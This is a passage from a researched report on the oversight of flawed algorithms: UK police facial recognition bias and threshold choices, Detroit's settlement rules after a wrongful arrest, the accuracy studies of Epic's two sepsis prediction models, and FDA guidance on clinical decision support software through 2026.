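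The association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, made a similar complaint. It said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The Home Office's main defence was that people, not the software, make every decision. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks the match again, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. On this view, a false match usually wastes a few minutes, while a threshold that hides the right person may let a rapist go free. The department's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) also claimed that searches could identify suspects in minutes, where older methods took about fourteen days. According to the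 documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025.

That record is weak evidence of safety. It depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and it leaves out people whom police questioned but did not arrest. The defence also depends on officers doing the checks. Police had responded to the test by reissuing existing training and guidance, so if officers were skipping the checks, little else protected innocent people from false matches. The Home Office asked the inspectorate to look into it.

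### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published its report on 11 November 2026. The inspectors wrote that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, which in a small number of cases led to what the inspectors called inappropriate investigative action. The inspectors also found officers searching with blurred photographs or pictures containing several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage, quotes these passages.

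The inspectors found that the human check, which the Home Office had said made the bias tolerable, sometimes failed. They also warned that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They did not find a large number of wrongful arrests, and "some investigators" could mean only a few.

Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to the inspectorate's figures as CaraComp reports them. The rate was 56% before the threshold went up in 2024. The two figures may cover different sets of searches, but the higher one does not suggest that forces had gone back to a stricter setting.

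Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, said policing remained committed to ethical and proportionate use. He was also pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". By then the ICO had also found weaknesses in an audit of five forces. It reported in August 2026 that the forces complied with data protection law less well in retrospective searches than in live face recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO asked for better training and records, and checks for bias.

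### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office's longer-term remedy is to replace the software. It chose an algorithm from Idemia, a French company, for a new national face-matching service, and the National Physical Laboratory tested that algorithm too. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the second test, at some settings the Idemia algorithm is highly accurate and does not vary significantly between demographic groups. The summary gives no error rates to compare with Cognitec's.

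In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the department expected it to be in use that year. But on 4 November, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised that forces could roll it out "from next year". At that point the algorithm had been tested, but the police had not installed it.

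The November announcement also called the new algorithm "without bias", which overstates the test result. The laboratory found suitable settings for it, but the Cognitec software also had a setting without significant variation in false matches. The problem arose in 2024 because the forces did not want to use that stricter setting. The Home Office intends to base the new service's settings on the laboratory's evidence, but police can still consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If the new software also returns fewer leads at its recommended setting, forces could ask for the same reversal.

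It is also unclear how much the bias finding contributed to the purchase. The Home Office presents the new algorithm as a response to the original test, but it bought the software through an open competition for a wider national service, and it had commissioned that test partly to guide future spending. The finding may have sped up a replacement that was coming anyway, or shaped what the department looked for.

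The government wants clearer law on police face recognition, and it opened a consultation on the day it published the laboratory's reports. In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office says the government intends to create an independent body to monitor police use and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police systems would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and forces would have to follow a legal code of practice.

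These were still plans in November 2026. Compulsory testing alone would not have prevented the events of 2024, when police chiefs had the test results and still went back to the lower threshold. To prevent a repeat, the new rules would have to specify what a force must do after a bad result, or let the watchdog overrule a choice of threshold.

### Detroit's rules after a wrongful arrest

In the United States, some of the firmest limits on police face searches came from a lawsuit over one arrest. Software wrongly matched Robert Williams's driving licence photo to a man on security video of a 2018 theft from a Detroit watch shop, according to CBS News' *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Police arrested Williams, who is Black, in 2020.

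The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on face recognition when its police used the search against him. The police department acknowledged that only general rules had applied at the time. It said in a statement, carried in WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*, that it later wrote a specific policy. That policy evidently wasn't enough, because Detroit police made further false arrests after face searches. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

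The city settled the Williams case on 28 June 2024. It paid $300,000 and accepted new rules, but the settlement did not require better software. Its rules govern what officers may do with a result:

- Officers may not arrest someone on the strength of a face search alone.
- They may not put someone in a photo lineup on the basis of a search alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
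- They may not arrest someone solely because a witness picked that person from a lineup held directly after a search.

Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) describes the limits on arrests and lineups. The lineup rules address the risk that a witness will repeat the software's mistake. The software picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well choose the same innocent person from a row of photographs. The police then seem to have two separate identifications, although both come from the same resemblance.

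The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, until 2028, according to the ACLU of Michigan. During that time, Detroit's police can't drop the rules if detectives find them inconvenient, the way Britain's police chiefs dropped the higher threshold. But the agreement binds only Detroit's department.

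The early evidence on compliance is encouraging but indirect. Detroit's searches fell considerably after the new policies took effect in August 2024. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that the department attributes the fall to the stricter rules. Ramis Wadood of the ACLU of Michigan agreed that the rules were having their intended effect, although he thought the right number of searches was zero. His agreement carries some weight because his side had sued the city. But a department that makes fewer searches can still misuse some of them, so the better test is whether officers had independent evidence in each case that went on to a lineup or an arrest.

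## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Treatment works best when it starts early, but the first symptoms are vague, and doctors often cannot tell which patients can go home with antibiotics and which will need intensive care. Epic, the hospital-software vendor, offered its customers a model meant to identify the dangerous cases sooner. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before a 2021 study showed that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases at a setting Epic recommended.

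Epic has since released a new version. Researchers have run both versions on the same patients, and Epic has told them how many customers use each one, so we have evidence on both whether the fix works and how widely it has spread.

### How the first version worked and spread

Epic's main product is an electronic health record, where hospital staff keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The sepsis model ran inside the record and gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff saw an alert when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

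Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input, such as a laboratory result or a patient's age, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit quirks of the training data. Epic chose the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It gave every customer the same weights, even if the customer's patients were different.

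Hospitals had good reasons to want Epic's model, since federal agencies judge them partly on how they handle sepsis and the model came inside software they already used. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017. Other accounts give a figure of hundreds of hospitals, which is compatible with Pew's count if some of the 170 run many hospitals each. The Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed the model, and there was no central place to report its failures.

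### What the model learned to detect

A developer training a model to recognise sepsis needs data on past patients, labelled by whether they had it. Epic labelled a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. It therefore trained the model to predict a proxy label, the billing record, rather than the illness itself. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, objected that departments and hospitals bill differently, so billing codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis.

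Epic also needed a start time for each case of sepsis. It used the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although the main reason to buy it was that doctors sometimes miss it. In Tech Brew (2021), Singh described this as predicting "what physicians are already doing".

The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Fifteen minutes later, the model processes the antibiotic order and raises the patient's score. If the patient does have sepsis, a test that ignored the timing would count this as a correct prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

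A later study at Michigan measured how much this mattered. The researchers used the scores that version 1 had given about 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and changed only the cut-off time for including scores. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to guessing, with only those from before the first order for a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

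### The Michigan test of 2021

Michigan's hospitals had a licence for the model. Singh, who chaired a committee that oversaw the health system's use of machine learning, noticed that no one had independently validated it. He, Andrew Wong and colleagues then tested it on Michigan's patients and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021.

The Michigan researchers used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The researchers defined sepsis much as Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention do, and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic had told customers to expect an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

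For the rest of the analysis, the researchers set the threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model then raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations, or about 6,900. About 840 of these patients had sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 septic patients, so its sensitivity was 33%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at any point in the stay. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

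The model also compared poorly with ordinary care. It flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the septic patients the model missed.

### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the conclusions in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the analysis and tuning that hospitals need to do before switching the model on. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that doctors and ward nurses would use a higher one and see fewer false alarms.

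A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases, and its AUROC would still have been 0.63.

Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a fair point, since sepsis kills so many people. But there would be about 38 alerts for each such patient, and the alerts would help only if they arrived in time and staff still paid attention to them.

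Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that they disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it starts. He considered a definition based on billing codes imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He also asked people on Twitter not to mock the company, but argued that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny because Epic controls the platform that other developers' models have to run on.

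The later Michigan study suggests how much the timing could matter. At one hospital, with one model, changing which scores were counted lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.62. That drop is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and the 0.63, so both sides may have calculated correctly. Michigan's choice is still better for a hospital, because a warning has to come before the doctor acts.

The model also performed poorly at some hospitals besides Michigan's. A 2023 study of version 1 covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine other hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lower at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

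### Version 2 and its dates

Epic's replacement for version 1 defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Version 1 used billing codes.

It is also a different type of model, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. Training builds many small decision trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees. Such a model can learn combinations that a weighted sum misses, for instance that a fast heartbeat means something different in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had surgery.

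Finally, each hospital can train version 2 on its own patients. Epic sets the model's structure and inputs, and the hospital supplies the records. Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 encounters, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

The changes closely match what the critics had asked for, but the dates make it doubtful that the 2021 paper caused them. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the paper came out, and released it to customers in August. The AI Incident Database's copy of that article is dated 2022, which puts the release in August 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026)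 puts it in November 2022. Epic may have released it in steps, but both dates put the release of version 2 between 14 and 17 months after the paper.

If Epic's account is right, the paper did not prompt the project. Only Epic has given the start date, and it did so after more than a year of criticism. Its account has some support, because Patel and colleagues note that several of Epic's other prediction tools also have second versions that hospitals can train on their own data. This looks more like a general upgrade than a response to one paper. IBM's new face-analysis model was also under way before Gender Shades.

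Epic's explanation for the old definition, that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, is less convincing. The 2013–2015 training data do predate Sepsis-3, but the consensus definition appeared in 2016, before hospitals began to adopt version 1. Epic could have retrained the model years earlier.

The paper may still have affected what Epic built between June 2021 and the release. It could have sped up the work or settled an internal argument about the definition. The overlap between the criticisms and the changes is only weak evidence of this, since most specialists would have recommended the same changes. Publication more likely affected customers, who now had a reason to test the old model and to want a new one. It is unknown whether Epic already knew about Michigan's results in February 2021.

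### The four-system test of 2026

Large-scale independent confirmation came in February 2026 from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), again with Andrew Wong as first author and Singh among his coauthors. The study covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Patients developed sepsis in 7,401 of them.

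All four systems had used version 1 for their alerts and had then switched to version 2, trained on their own patients. After the switch, version 1 kept calculating scores, but nobody on the wards saw them. The researchers could therefore compare both models' scores for the same patients, and they discarded every score from after sepsis had begun.

To put the hospitals on an equal footing, they chose for each one the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of cases:

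| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

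On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. At 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 did better at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. It also matched the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had told the researchers to expect, whereas version 1 had fallen far short of the company's figures in 2021.

Version 2 is better than the old model, but by less than the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 in 2021 and 0.92 at MetroHealth suggests, because the old model also reached 0.84 at one of the four systems. The 2021 study covered hospitalizations, while the 2026 study included everyone who came through the emergency department. Many of those people had minor problems and left within hours, and a model can easily rank them below someone with sepsis. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, the typical visit lasted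 about five hours. Wong and colleagues add that version 2 is probably better at spotting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay.

The new model also passed the check that its predecessor had failed. Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, a blood test used when sepsis is suspected. Version 2's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so its accuracy mostly did not depend on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Among the cases it caught, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

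The definition of sepsis is still partly circular. To count as septic, a patient needed organ trouble and a suspected infection, which the researchers inferred from orders for a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counted as not having sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, making the alert more likely to count as correct. This would have favoured version 2, since only its alerts were visible. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

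Version 2 also gave no reliable warning for some of the sickest arrivals. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

### The remaining false alarms

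Version 2 still produces many false alarms, mostly because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 4% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, and roughly seven out of eight patients flagged by version 2 did not. Version 1 would have flagged many more patients to find the same number of cases.

One patient can set off many alerts, so the last column of the table shows the load staff would experience. Michigan's staff would have had to deal with 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. To find patients who would develop sepsis at any point in their stay, staff at the four systems would have had to deal with only four to eight alerts per case. That might suit a watchlist better than an interruption at the bedside.

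The score needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could detect a very different share of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first.

However, silencing may do harm. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. Like most studies, they first judged each hospitalization by its highest score, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. They argue that this method overstates the model's accuracy. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm, and the method ignores false alarms that septic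 patients set off more than eight hours before sepsis began.

They then evaluated the scores as a nurse would see them. For every hour after the first two, they took the patient's highest recent score and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. When they silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They say this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the silence then covers the hours when a warning would help.

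These hospitals used Epic's general version, which had not been trained on their own patients. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems that had all trained the model on local patients. They found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. The two studies also averaged their results differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap in AUROC local training would close.

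Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in and around Boston. The hospital group trained the model on about 250,000 encounters, then ran it for almost six months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so the alerts could not influence their orders. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The improvement therefore holds even under definitions the model was not trained on.

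But in 68% of these encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms across all encounters, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged about a fifth of all patients, of whom 11% had sepsis. At every threshold Dutta and colleagues tested, at least half of the flagged patients never developed sepsis.

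Dutta and colleagues also rechecked whether the model was relying on doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Version 1's AUROC had dropped to 0.47 at Michigan when researchers used only scores from before treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, version 2's AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, so the model may still draw on some signs of the doctors' concern.

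### Two versions in use

According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported that 125 organizations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1. The older model therefore still had more customers about three years after version 2 was released. Counting hospitals instead might give a different result, because an organization may run one hospital or dozens, but Epic's figures do not include the number of hospitals using version 1.

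Whether the flaw is fixed therefore depends on the hospital. Epic has changed the model, customers that run 731 hospitals have installed the new version, and outsiders have confirmed that it is better. Other hospitals may still use the version that Michigan tested in 2021. Some of the organizations on version 1 may have raised their alert thresholds or started ignoring the alerts, but neither would fix the model itself.

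At least one health system adopted the old model after the new one was available. Harris Health, the public system in Houston, switched on version 1 in December 2022. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 visits there during 2023. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, they found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Harris Health may have planned the installation long before version 2 came out, but the published criticism was a year and a half old when it switched the model on.

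Training version 2 on a hospital's own data makes it more accurate, but the work and cost involved probably explain some of the delay. To do this, a hospital has to match its data to the model's inputs, train the model, test it and choose a new threshold. A large academic system has specialists for this, but a small hospital may not, and it could need years to collect 35,000 encounters.

The continued use of version 1 also weakens Epic's answer to the most recent criticism, a March 2026 analysis in which Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside studies of the company's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Two other tools also fell below Epic's figures: the one that predicts readmission to hospital scored 0.70 against Epic's 0.73, and the one that predicts death within a year scored 0.76 against 0.89. But a tool that warns of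 general deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported.

Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models. It cited the four-system test as independent validation of the current sepsis model and said it already advised customers to validate and adapt its tools locally, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. All three sepsis studies did test version 1. But more than 100 organizations were still using that version the previous August, so the 0.65 was the more relevant number for their patients.

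### Effects on patients

A more accurate alarm saves lives only if staff respond by doing something they would not otherwise have done. Many stopped responding to version 1. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

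Even so, the best evidence of benefit comes from the period before version 2. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomized study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For about half of them, a warning from Epic's system appeared in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, Siwicki reports no increase in harmful treatment such as overdoses of antibiotics or fluids.

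The result suggests that a mediocre model can help when someone has a clear duty to act on it. But it comes from a single hospital system and cannot show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the pharmacist. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* discusses a STAT report about another health system, which had about 30 false alarms for each true one. That system found the tool useful only after it sent the alerts to a dedicated team that decided when to call the ward.

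Claims that the model reduces deaths have less support. Epic said in 2021 that its system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives", and cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked it to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes from the model's alerts, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. They consider that study highly open to bias. Sepsis cases were identified from billing codes, and a hospital that is looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

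Sepsis alerts in general look more promising. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds that the risk of death was about 19% lower where hospitals used alerts. But many of the systems studied had little in common with Epic's.

There is no such evidence yet for version 2. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and the hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study never showed the scores to clinicians. A health system could test whether the new version helps patients by switching it on in randomly chosen wards or hospitals and comparing death rates and antibiotic use there with those in the rest.

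## American rules for hospital prediction software since 2022

Epic supplied its first sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Since 2022 the FDA has said that software of this kind needs its review. A second federal office has made vendors of health record software disclose information about their prediction models, though it now wants to drop that requirement. If enforced, rules like these could make vendors carry out repairs that would otherwise be voluntary.

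### The exemption in the Cures Act

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals decide how to care for a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four conditions that such software has to meet. In plain words:

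1. **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. **Information:** it works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports or offers recommendations to a health professional.
4. **Independent review:** it lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

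A program that warns of a dangerous drug interaction can meet all four criteria, since a doctor can look the interaction up. A sepsis score is harder to classify because a number from 0 to 100 may not count as a recommendation, and a nurse can't easily check the weights that produced it.

Companies are the first to judge whether their own product is exempt, and for almost six years they had only draft guidance to help them. The drafts date from December 2017 and September 2019, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, told MedTech Dive that people had distinguished between diagnosing sepsis and predicting it, and weren't sure that a prediction made software a device. Epic's model spread through American hospitals during those years.

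### The 2022 guidance

The FDA published its final guidance on 28 September 2022 and resolved most of that doubt against the vendors. According to Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, a consultancy's transcript of the document, the FDA decided that software fails the recommendation condition if it gives a risk score for a specific disease, which the agency treated as a specific diagnostic output, or if it supports time-critical decisions. Both interpretations applied to sepsis models. The agency's examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts staff.

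The FDA based its reasoning on automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a computer's suggestion too much. A doctor who sees a single answer may accept it without looking further, especially when in a hurry. The bias can also lead people to do nothing because no alert appeared, which is a danger with a model that misses two thirds of cases.

Classifying software as a device does not ban it, but it does require the maker to give the FDA evidence of how well the software works, report harmful events and control later design changes. FDA guidance sets out how the agency interprets the law. The guidance is not itself binding, and a company may argue for a different interpretation.

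### The industry's petition

The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. According to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the coalition accused the agency of an "end run around" the Cures Act, arguing that Congress had meant to exempt software that supports doctors and shows them how it reached its conclusion. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer involved in the petition, had earlier ridiculed the notion that "mere software can 'direct' doctors what to do". Senator Bill Cassidy also wrote that the FDA had disregarded Congress's intent, as Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Draws More Criticism, This Time From Congress* reports.

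Thompson had a point, since many doctors ignored Epic's alerts. But the petitioners' case is weaker on independent review, because even a sceptical doctor can't work back through a statistical model's inputs before deciding what to do for a deteriorating patient.

The FDA denied the petition on 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office. According to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025), the agency reasoned that because Congress had written "recommendations" in the plural, it exempted software that offers options but not software that gives one answer. The agency responded to the complaint that the guidance would impede new products by saying that "innovation is meaningless if there is no assurance" of safety and effectiveness. On the same day, it rejected a separate petition arguing that the guidance restricted doctors' freedom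 of speech.

### What the 2026 revision relaxed

A year later, under the Trump administration, the FDA replaced the guidance. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes that were "more than minor".

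The biggest change is for software that gives a single answer. The FDA still says such software fails the recommendation condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also deleted the sentence that treated every disease risk score as a specific diagnostic output, and it now accepts a more general explanation of how an algorithm works.

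The FDA also removed time-critical decisions from the recommendation condition but kept them in the independent review condition. It reasoned that a professional making an urgent decision probably won't have time to check the basis for the software's recommendation.

The practical effect depends on the product:

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatment options | Exempt if it meets the other conditions | Same |
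| Longer-term risk of a heart attack or similar event | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce if no other option is appropriate |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device | Device |

Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. McDermott's description fits a calculator of long-term heart risk, whose maker has been largely excused from review, while Covington's and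 Cooley's fit sepsis alerts.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the new guidance does not exempt urgent tools, although some readers went further than McDermott and concluded that it did. The guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), still lists the sepsis alarm as a device. In 2022 the FDA said only that the alarm failed the recommendation condition, but it now says the alarm fails the independent review condition too. The leniency toward software that gives a single answer applies only when the software meets every other condition, so it can't cover a sepsis alarm.

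The FDA reissued the document on 29 January to delete some leftover references to time-critical decisions. The sepsis example remained, and Faruq and Deoras presented it again at a public webinar in March. The FDA also still treats any software that uses hourly heart-rate and blood-oxygen readings to warn of a patient's deterioration as a device, so the rules probably also cover hospital alarms for conditions other than sepsis.

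### Enforcement

There appears to be no public record of the FDA acting against a vendor or hospital for using an unreviewed sepsis tool. When the 2022 guidance came out, neither Epic's tool nor the one sold by Cerner, a rival records vendor, had FDA clearance. Epic declined to comment on the guidance. An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had "discretion on when to take appropriate risk-based actions". Thompson expected the agency to apply the guidance to a lot of software already on sale.

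That hasn't visibly happened for sepsis software. Many organizations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis software almost three years later. In May 2026 the FDA's category for sepsis-prediction software held only two products, neither of them Epic's, according to *FDA Product Code SAK*.

The agency has been willing to act elsewhere. In 2023 it sent the heart pump maker Abiomed a warning letter over software that the company had treated as unregulated. Arnall Golden Gregory's *There Must Be Some Misunderstanding* (2023) describes the dispute as being about whether the software was a device. Medtech Insight's *Abiomed Letter Underscores Questions On FDA’s Clinical Decision Support Guidance* reports that the letter renewed the industry's complaints about the guidance.

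The FDA has not explained why it left sepsis tools alone, but one likely reason is practical. It had authorised no sepsis software until April 2024, so a crackdown before then would have left hospitals with no authorised replacement, and some would have lost an alarm that their staff had learned to use well. This reason is weaker now that authorised products exist, although hospitals would still need time and money to switch.

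It is also unclear how the rules apply to software that hospitals build for themselves. Thompson said the 2022 guidance did not address the question, and that the FDA has traditionally not regulated the practice of medicine. Epic's second version is partly a local product when a hospital trains it, but Epic designs it and supplies it to many customers. Thompson thought vendors in that position have to comply.

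### The two sepsis products that sought review

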